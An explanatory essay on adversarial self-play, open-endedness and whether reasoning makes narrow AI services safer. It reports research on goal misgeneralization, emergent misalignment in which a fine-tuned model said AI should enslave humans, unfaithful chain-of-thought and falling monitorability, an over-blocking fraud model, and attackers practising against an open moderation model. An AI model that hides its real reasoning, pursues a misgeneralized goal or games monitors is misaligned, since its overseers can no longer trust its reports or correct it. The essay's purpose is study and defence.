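Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end once the hiders locked the ramps away. Players could ride boxes because a quirk in the simulation let them push themselves along while holding the box they were standing on.

This is good evidence that competition can produce a series of skills that nobody specified. But fewer strategies appeared when the worlds were less varied, and training failed altogether with batches a quarter of the usual size or smaller. On several tests of other abilities, such as navigation and construction, players with hide-and-seek experience learned only modestly faster or did only modestly better than players starting from scratch. The new strategies also took millions of games to appear, so they show adaptation during training. A trained hider could lock up ramps by habit, without working out what a seeker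 might do with them.

A learning system can compete against an obstacle course instead of an opponent, as in Uber AI's POET. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that invents courses for simulated two-legged walkers while training the walkers to complete them. The program also moves walkers between courses. Wang and colleagues found these transfers essential because skills learned on one course could help walkers on another in ways that were hard to predict. The paper's subtitle describes the system as "endlessly" generating challenges, but Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) acknowledged in *Enhanced POET* that the original system had been unable to show its full potential.

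### Why a contest can go in circles

Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by training each new version to beat the last. If it starts with rock, the next version plays paper, the one after that plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Every version beats the one before, yet the program never gets better. The simulated spam contest of 2004 cycled in much the same way.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain when this happens. They write *φ*(*v*, *w*) for the advantage of player *v* over player *w*. In a transitive game, each player has a rating *f*, and *φ*(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*). Progress is cumulative, because a player who beats the champion also beats everyone the champion beats. In a cyclic game, each player's average advantage over all opponents is zero, so a player who beats some opponents must lose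 to others.

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) shows how to separate them. A player's rating is its average result against everyone, and the part of the results that the ratings don't explain is cyclic. Suppose A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 3, and A draws with C. If we count each player as drawing with itself, the ratings are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C.

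| Match | Result | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| B against C | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| A against C | 0 | +2 | −2 |

The last column shows rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 points. According to *A-PSRO* (2023), real games usually have both parts, and learning algorithms often get stuck in the cyclic one. A developer who only checks that each version beats the previous one can't tell whether the program is improving overall or repeating a cycle.

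### Keeping old opponents

The usual way to stop this cycling is to train against a pool of past opponents. If the rock-paper-scissors program always chose the best reply to the average of its earlier versions, its overall record of moves would approach one third rock, one third paper and one third scissors. No opponent can gain an advantage over that mixture, so the cycling ends there, and so does the program's learning.

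Balduzzi and colleagues tested training against a pool of players on strongly cyclic games in which players divide limited resources among several contests. It did much better than ordinary self-play. Their best method also encouraged the players in the pool to specialize in what they were already good at, so that the pool covered more strategies.

DeepMind used a more elaborate pool for AlphaStar, its program for StarCraft II, a video game where players build economies and armies in real time. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, and Google DeepMind (2019) reported that this was enough to beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. It then trained in a league. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes three groups of players:

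- Main agents trained against themselves and all past players in the league.
- Main exploiters trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters trained against all past players, to find weaknesses of the league as a whole.

From time to time, each player added a frozen copy of itself to the league. Exploiters could then restart from the version that imitated humans and look for a different weakness. An exploiter only had to expose weaknesses for the other players to fix, so it didn't need to be a good all-round player. The final program was rated above 99.8% of officially ranked human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

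### How amateurs' tricks beat superhuman Go programs

AlphaZero-style programs usually train without exploiters, which may have left them with serious blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against a version of KataGo that played far better than any human.

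The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. Human experts have learned to do the same without a computer's help. The attacker is a poor player in general, so amateurs beat it. Yet it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, who can easily beat amateurs. This cycle includes a superhuman player, although earlier theoretical work had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve.

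More search at run time helped KataGo surprisingly little. Even when it examined 10 million positions before each move, the attacker won 72% of games. The search uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and the network evaluates rings of stones incorrectly.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developers had already started a small fraction of its training games from positions with rings. Tseng and colleagues trained another copy for nine rounds, and in each round an attacker learned to beat the program before the program learned to beat the attacker. They also built a new Go program from a transformer, in case KataGo's type of network was the problem. They then trained new attackers against each program.

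| Repair | Positions searched per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differ between rows, so the percentages can't be used to rank the repairs. Most of the attackers used a new variety of ring, which a human could deal with as easily as the old one. The attacker in the first row used a different trick, which got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. Training that attacker took only 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

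Each repaired version of the program in the nine rounds did learn to beat the attacker it had trained against in over 95% of games. The attacker that won 81% of games against the final version won only 4% when that version searched 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues concluded that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that training on enough different attacks might eventually work. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation in the nine rounds as learning to defend against them.

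Ju and colleagues reported better results for a network that mixes transformer layers with the usual kind. It reduced the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 existing games and didn't train a new attacker against the network, the test the other repairs failed.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the problem. A program that plays only against itself may never encounter a ring attack, because neither side tries one. This gives reason to doubt that competition will make a narrow service reliable. Go has fixed rules, a small set of legal moves and programs far better than any person, yet competition left a weakness that a beginner could learn to avoid.

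### What does "open-ended" mean?

It is hard to say whether any of these contests could continue for ever without a definition of what would have to continue. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness in terms of an observer who watches what a system produces and tries to predict what comes next. Let *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting the product at time *T* after seeing everything up to an earlier time *t*. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

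- **Novelty:** for any *t* and any later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ that is harder to predict, so that on average *ℓ*(*t*, *T*′) > *ℓ*(*t*, *T*).
- **Learnability:** seeing more of the history always helps, so that if *t* < *t*′ < *T*, then on average *ℓ*(*t*′, *T*) < *ℓ*(*t*, *T*).

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it may stay novel, but it isn't learnable, because seeing earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. The rock-paper-scissors program isn't open-ended either, since anyone who has watched one full cycle can predict the rest.

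Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, open-ended. During training it kept producing strategies that surprised experts, and the experts improved by studying them. But the researchers call it narrow, because playing Go can't lead to discoveries that combine several fields.

A system can also be open-ended for only a limited time. Hughes and colleagues say that AdA, the DeepMind agent that adapted to new tasks in a simulated world, stopped producing much novelty after about a month of training. They attribute this to the limited variety of its tasks and the limited size of its network.

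Endless novelty doesn't imply unlimited ability. If the observer's errors were 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, each product would be harder to predict than the last, but the error would never reach 1. The definition also measures surprise rather than skill, so a system could satisfy it by finding ever more unusual ways to play a game it had already mastered.

### Language models that write fighting programs

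Core War is a programming game from 1984. Its programs, called warriors, share a memory of about 8,000 cells, and each tries to keep running while making the others crash. A common attack is to write an invalid instruction where an opponent is about to execute it. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues at MIT and the Japanese company Sakana AI used the game to study an arms race driven by a language model.

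In each round, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, proposed changes to existing warriors. A simulator ran the battles and kept the best warrior of each type, so one early success didn't crowd out other approaches. The winner of the round then joined the opponents that the next warrior had to beat.

Kumar and colleagues first ran a version with a single round, in which each warrior evolved to beat one of 294 warriors written by people. Of the human-written warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% of them, because each was specialized to beat its own opponent.

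With more rounds, the warriors became better against human-written opponents they had never faced. The best warrior in the paper beat 80% of them. When each new warrior had to beat as many as ten previous champions instead of only the latest, cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A fell by 77%.

However, the changes became smaller each round. Warriors from separate runs also behaved increasingly alike, although their code stayed different. This looks more like slow progress towards one good all-round strategy than growth without limit. Some of the slowdown came from the experiment's design, because each new opponent made up a smaller share of a growing list. In preliminary tests, larger language models didn't do significantly better.

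The language model's weights never changed, and the finished warriors were ordinary programs. Adaptation happened in the process that wrote and selected the warriors, much as it does in a retraining pipeline. Competition can therefore make a product more general without making it learn as it runs.

Kumar and colleagues describe Foundation Model Self-Play, a 2025 system by Dharna, Lu and Clune in which language models write the strategies for both sides of two games. One game is a pursuit, and the other involves attacking and defending a language model. Hughes and colleagues had argued that language models suit this work because they have absorbed human ideas of what is interesting, so a model could both propose new problems and pick out the ones worth solving.

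Such a system still needs a reliable way to tell whether a solution works. The Core War simulator provides one, because a warrior either survives or crashes. The language model that wrote itself advice on payment fraud had no such check and ended up blocking far too many payments. A model that sets its own problems and grades its own answers can drift in the same way.

### Are spam and fraud becoming a closed loop?

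In issue 440 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Clark predicted that the world would come to resemble Core War, with millions of AI agents improving under competition in areas from cybersecurity to economics. Spam and fraud are useful test cases because they have been adversarial for decades. They differ from the games in ways that have so far limited what competition can produce.

A fraud model can only give a payment a score, whereas a hider in a hide-and-seek game can move, grab and lock, and can combine these actions into a strategy that nobody foresaw. Competition can make the fraud model's score more accurate, and perhaps make the computation behind it more complicated, but the model can't discover a new kind of action. When mail services needed to read text in pictures or examine the page behind a link, engineers had to add those abilities.

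Feedback is also much slower. Hide-and-seek players received a reward at every step and still needed 380 million games to discover that they could ride a box. If a payment firm waits two months for cardholders to dispute charges, ten rounds of attack and response take 20 months.

Finally, the two sides don't train together. The opponent is a person, or uses models that the defender can't practise against. An opponent can also leave for an easier target, but a seeker can't. The mathematical split into transitive and cyclic parts also fits poorly, because it assumes that both sides play the same role, while a spammer and a filter play different ones.

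Some of these differences are shrinking, mostly to the attacker's advantage. Spammers already use language models, apparently in part to test different wordings of the same message. A spammer with test accounts can find out in seconds whether a message arrived, and a fraudster learns just as quickly whether a payment went through. Software could use those results to write the next attempt without waiting for a person. Such a program could easily send the tens of thousands of test messages used in Lowd and Meek's experiments, which would be tedious for a human spammer.

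Attackers may also gain the access that made the Go attacks possible. Mail services don't let outsiders run their filters privately, but anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard. If a platform used it for moderation, an attacker could practise on an identical copy and would only have to guess the platform's policy. Defenders' models are becoming less restricted too, as platforms have them write out their reasoning instead of giving only a score, and let them suggest new rules.

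Slow labels are harder to change, but a developer can avoid waiting for them by simulating the attacker as well. Kumar and colleagues suggest using algorithms like theirs to attack systems before release. The attacker and the service would then train against each other with immediate feedback, and the service could improve much faster than it does now. But it would be preparing for the attacks that the simulation allows, and Go programs had played millions of games against themselves without learning to protect a ring of stones.

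## Does a service become less safe when it reasons about each case?

Waymo's taxis, Chrome's scam warnings and policy-reading moderation models all reason about each case. If the argument from stored heuristics is right, this should make them more dangerous than a plain filter. The worry combines three claims: that new inputs push services to adapt at run time, that this adaptation amounts to optimization, and that the model may optimize for something its developers didn't intend. Each claim can be true while the next is false, so evidence for one shouldn't count as evidence for all three.

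Rare scenes and changing rules led engineers to add reasoning to self-driving taxis and content moderation, while mail and payment services dealt with most new tricks in other ways. The meta-learning experiments show that training can also produce run-time learning that nobody programmed, but none of the filters, fraud models or driving systems described so far is known to learn this way.

### Which kinds of adaptation involve a search?

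Run-time adaptation counts as optimization only if the model searches for options that serve an internal objective. A self-driving taxi does this if it generates several paths and picks the one with the best score, but a moderation model can match a post to a rule without such a search. How worrying the adaptation is also depends on where it came from and how long it lasts.

| | Ends with the case | Carries over to later cases |
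|---|---|---|
| **Designers added it** | A moderation model reasons about one post and starts afresh with the next | A fraud model writes itself advice and reads it with every later payment |
| **It arose in training** | A transformer fits a formula to the examples in its input | A network develops its own way of planning and stores what it learns between tasks |

Designers have the most control when they write the search themselves. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the reward and passing its predictions to a hand-written search. Training then favours accurate predictions, even where a wrong prediction would happen to lead to a good action. Designers have less control over a language model's written reasoning, because they can ask for it and read it but can't read the computation that produces it.

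Adaptation that carries over from one case to the next is riskier because mistakes accumulate. Suppose a mail filter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a false general lesson from each message, such as that invoices from a certain country are always scams. If it forgets everything after each message, a false lesson affects only one message. If it saves its lessons in a file, the file has a 63% chance of containing at least one false lesson after 10,000 messages, and that lesson will affect every later message it applies to. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues discussed a network that could store its state from one training episode to the next, and called it completely hypothetical. A language model with a file of notes now has much the same ability.

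An agent that keeps learning can also change its own inputs. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. The agent never stopped learning and couldn't start over. At first it was so bad at chopping that chopping faster always earned it more. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down every tree in most copies of its world and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the experimenters let the regrowth rate fall to zero, the trees never came back.

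### Competent pursuit of the wrong thing

Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent in a maze that might aim for red things instead of doors. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained real agents with the same kind of ambiguity about the goal. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The computer generates each level, so the agent can't memorize a route. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

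When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, because it had learned to move right. In a similar experiment, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese in the top right corner of many different mazes, and kept heading for that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to collect every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to pick up the keys displayed in its inventory.

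A competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that breaks down. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every time, with an expert to follow. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated large penalties, although its input included its rewards and it could have noticed. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The agent is similar to a service that reasons about each case, because it works out the order afresh each time by watching its partner. It adapted as it had in training, but its new partner was a bad source of information.

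These experiments are good evidence that training with the correct reward can produce a model that competently does the wrong thing. They are much weaker evidence about hidden optimization, which Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate or address. The CoinRun agent was a feedforward network, so it processed each screen in a single pass and kept no memory of earlier screens. A stored rule to move right and avoid obstacles would explain its behaviour.

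The formal definition doesn't require a search either. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ. *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) is the probability of that path if the agent pursues some reward, averaged over possible rewards, and *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ) is its probability under an arbitrary policy with no goal. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) is higher than *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ). In a small grid world, they gave a policy that reliably went to the goal's old position a 99.99% probability of being an agent. A policy that had memorized one route and moved randomly elsewhere got 7%. But the calculation uses only the path, so a policy made of stored rules could also get 99.99%.

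One result suggests that no single goal guided the CoinRun agent. During training, one part of the system chose moves while another estimated how much reward remained. The estimates were highest when the agent was beside the wall at the end of the level. When the experimenters made that wall permeable, the agent walked straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. If it had chosen its moves to maximize the estimate, it would have stopped there.

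This creates a problem for the original argument about narrow services, which treated the failures of stored heuristics as isolated errors. The CoinRun agent shows that stored rules could produce a series of actions that consistently lead towards the wrong result. A spam filter can't do this, since it only outputs a score, but a self-driving taxi could. Keeping reasoning out of a service that acts over many steps therefore doesn't guarantee that its mistakes will be random or harmless.

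### Steady inputs can hide the wrong goal

Small changes to the training data often fixed these failures. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where an agent collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step games had almost always had monsters around, so in 200-step games it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters. An agent trained on 100-step games had experienced a world without monsters, and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

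Varied inputs therefore have two opposite effects on safety. They may favour models that search, as the toy model suggests, but they also help training separate the intended goal from others that would produce the same behaviour on narrower inputs. Hubinger and colleagues point out that when many objectives fit the training data equally well, most models that do well in training will have the wrong one. A service with narrow, steady inputs may be less likely to develop an objective of its own, but any objective it does develop may be more likely to be wrong.

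Variety in the training data helps only if it separates the intended objective from features that usually accompany it. CoinRun's levels already differed in their layouts and obstacles, but this didn't help while the coin stayed in the same place. Similarly, if every scam in a mail filter's training data came from a newly registered domain, the filter might learn to detect new domains instead of scams. Another million messages like these wouldn't correct it, but a few hundred scams from hijacked accounts might. A more complex environment can also make the problem worse, because it contains more features that a system could learn to pursue in place of the intended objective.

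Adaptation after training can sometimes correct a wrong goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports on an agent that trained with the coin always on the right, then kept learning in levels where the coin was elsewhere. It generalized to the correct goal without any information about rewards in the new levels. This is only one method in one simple game, but it is evidence against assuming that a frozen model is always safer.

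### Does a bounded task leave room for long plans?

Drexler responded to the worry about hidden goals in his report for the Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that if an objective is bounded in space, time and scope, distant effects add nothing to the score, so optimization doesn't aim at them. If the score also includes penalties for side effects and resource use, stronger optimization reduces both. He wrote that systems optimized this way would have no spare time for thinking about world domination.

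This reply allows a service to reason. Drexler thought that even agents trained with curiosity and imagination in human-like worlds could perform bounded tasks safely, because learning human-like skills doesn't give an agent human life goals. But he thought such agents carried special risks, since they could act flexibly in the physical world or manipulate people.

He also thought that developers could control a system without understanding its internal workings, because they know what information it receives and can observe which other services it uses. In his example, it would be unremarkable for a system that organizes food production to consult services for preparing food, but consulting services for making poisons should trigger a warning.

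The main weakness is that a model's objective may extend beyond its task. Suppose developers score a mail filter one message at a time. If two models give the same answers, training can't distinguish one that aims to sort the current message correctly from one that aims to have all future mail sorted correctly. Drexler could reply that thinking about future mail takes computation, so a penalty on computation would tend to remove such thinking. That is reasonable for a small filter, but less so for a large model with computation to spare.

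Rohin Shah, first author of the paper on the sphere and tree experiments, accepted part of this reply. In the discussion under his summary of Drexler's report, he wrote that it was reasonable to expect specialized systems not to run broad searches for long-term plans, but that he would still worry about learned optimizers. He also pointed out that a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning could plan while in use if it had an external memory.

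Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, raised a different problem. A service that writes plans might finish within its time limit and still produce a dangerous plan. A plan to cure cancer, for example, could include deceiving anyone who might interfere. Rohin Shah answered that the dangerous steps would then belong to the plan and not to the service, which seemed easier to deal with, though he admitted he couldn't really say why. People can at least read a plan before they carry it out. The problem hardly arises for a service that produces a spam score, but it becomes serious when another program carries out the plan immediately.

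Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed with Drexler that specialized services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do everything. His main objection was that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. To write his essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he didn't see how to divide that work among separate services.

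Ngo's case rested partly on learning at run time. He argued that it is more efficient to combine services that need similar abilities, and that a system that learns new tasks as quickly as a person doesn't need retraining for each one. He thought such a system would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense. He also worried about the service that directs all the others. To carry out and monitor complicated plans, it would need broad knowledge of the world and might have to train on very long tasks. If it had a goal of its own, it could use the other services to pursue it.

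These objections are stronger against a whole economy of services than against a single filter or taxi. Even a filter that learns each user's preferences does far less than an overseer that allocates work to thousands of systems. But the objections do apply to a pipeline in which a language model decides what to retrain, because the model directs other systems and sees the results over many months.

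Some of the disagreement comes from treating general ability and goals as the same thing. John Maxwell, a commenter on the summary, suggested that the two are independent. He argued that developers could replace the algorithm in each service with one general learning algorithm without making the services more like agents. Rohin Shah mostly agreed, but predicted that if such an algorithm existed, someone would use it to build an agent for the economic benefits. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, could do only one thing but behaved as if it had a goal. On this view, more general reasoning doesn't give a service a goal, but makes any goal it has more dangerous.

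### Narrow by training or narrow by instruction

The 2019 debate mostly concerned services that developers would train for particular tasks. Drexler expected abilities far from a system's task to be "reliably absent", much as an image-recognition system could not prove theorems. Many services now start as general language models, which developers adapt with further training or with instructions alone. These models can already reason and learn from context, even if the service's inputs change little, and they keep abilities unrelated to the service's task. For instance, gpt-oss-safeguard can still answer general-knowledge questions.

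Such a service is kept narrow by its instructions, but a model can also generalize wrongly from instructions. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten example conversations in which a computer works out a sum such as *j* + *o* − 6 after asking for the two unknown values. The instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known. When the sum had no unknown values, as in 6 + 2, Gopher still asked a question such as "What's 6?" before answering, as if it had to ask at least one.

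No weights changed in this experiment, so the mistake came from how the model interpreted its prompt. The harm was trivial, but a moderation model could make a similar mistake. If all ten of its example violations contained a link, it might assume that a violation must contain one, even if the written policy had no such requirement.

Further training can cause a less predictable problem. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen with a model trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer-security class. The first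 model had apparently learned something about the intention behind the code as well as how to write it. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for ways to train a model on a narrow task without the side effects. They varied the learning schedule, which controls how quickly the weights change during training, but didn't find a version that fitted the training data equally well and clearly behaved better elsewhere. They also found that the narrow training changed the network's internal activity in similar ways on the training examples and on unrelated test questions, which suggests that it altered parts of the network that many tasks share.

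The damage was uneven. Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal activity before the extra training to help predict which questions would go wrong, and developers might be able to use such predictions to decide what to test. A mail company that tested its adapted model only on mail could easily miss the problem.

It isn't clear how much this threatens ordinary services. Betley and colleagues trained their model to do something harmful, while a spam filter learns to label harmful messages correctly. Training a language model to write convincing scams, in order to test a filter, would be closer to their experiment. The danger also depends on what the model can do. A badly behaved model that can only output 0 or 1 may give wrong verdicts, but it can't give users malicious advice. Waymo similarly has a separate validation layer that can block a path regardless of the reasoning behind it.

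Emergent misalignment comes from building a narrow service out of a general model. Unlike the problem that Hubinger and colleagues described, it doesn't require varied inputs or a search process that developed during training for the narrow task. Restricting the service's inputs therefore wouldn't remove the misalignment, though it might keep out the questions that reveal it.

### Can reasoning make a service safer?

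We have to compare any danger from reasoning with the danger of not reasoning. A human driver can work out why a police car is weaving across the road, but a service that only applies old rules to new cases may do harm even though it has no goal. It will also repeat the mistake until someone fixes it.

Reasoning can also make a model harder to attack. In January 2025 OpenAI reported that giving its o1 models more time to reason often reduced the success rate of attacks, in many cases to nearly zero, though there were important exceptions. This is possibly because a model with more time can notice that an instruction comes from a scammer's web page and not from its operator. More reasoning time would then help services that have to read text written by attackers.

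Extra computation helps less when the model's judgement is wrong, which is why deeper search didn't protect KataGo from the ring attack. Deeper search helped much more against one new attacker after KataGo had trained against others, so reasoning and training can complement each other.

More time could also reveal a bad objective that a short test wouldn't detect. Hubinger and colleagues describe a model that can achieve its objective through either a simple strategy its developers would approve of or a complicated one they wouldn't. The model behaves well until it has run long enough to find the complicated strategy. They offer no evidence of this in a real service, but testers can allow for this possibility by giving a model at least as much reasoning time as it will have in use.

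Another advantage of written reasoning is that people can inspect it, which they can't do with a spam score. How useful this is depends on whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. The driving models whose paths barely changed when researchers removed their explanations are further evidence that written reasoning can be unfaithful.

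In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitorability, roughly how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. A company that replaces the model behind its service with a more capable one therefore can't assume that the new model's written reasoning will be as informative.

Even partly faithful reasoning can expose a repeated fault. Suppose a moderation model is biased by users' names, but mentions the name in only a quarter of the cases where it affects the verdict. A reviewer who reads one such case will probably miss the bias, but a reviewer who reads 20 has a 99.7% chance of seeing at least one mention, if the omissions are independent. Reading explanations is therefore a good way to find recurring faults, but a poor way to stop a single bad decision. If the model never mentions names, the explanations won't reveal the bias, and the reviewer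 will have to change the names on some posts and check whether the verdicts change.
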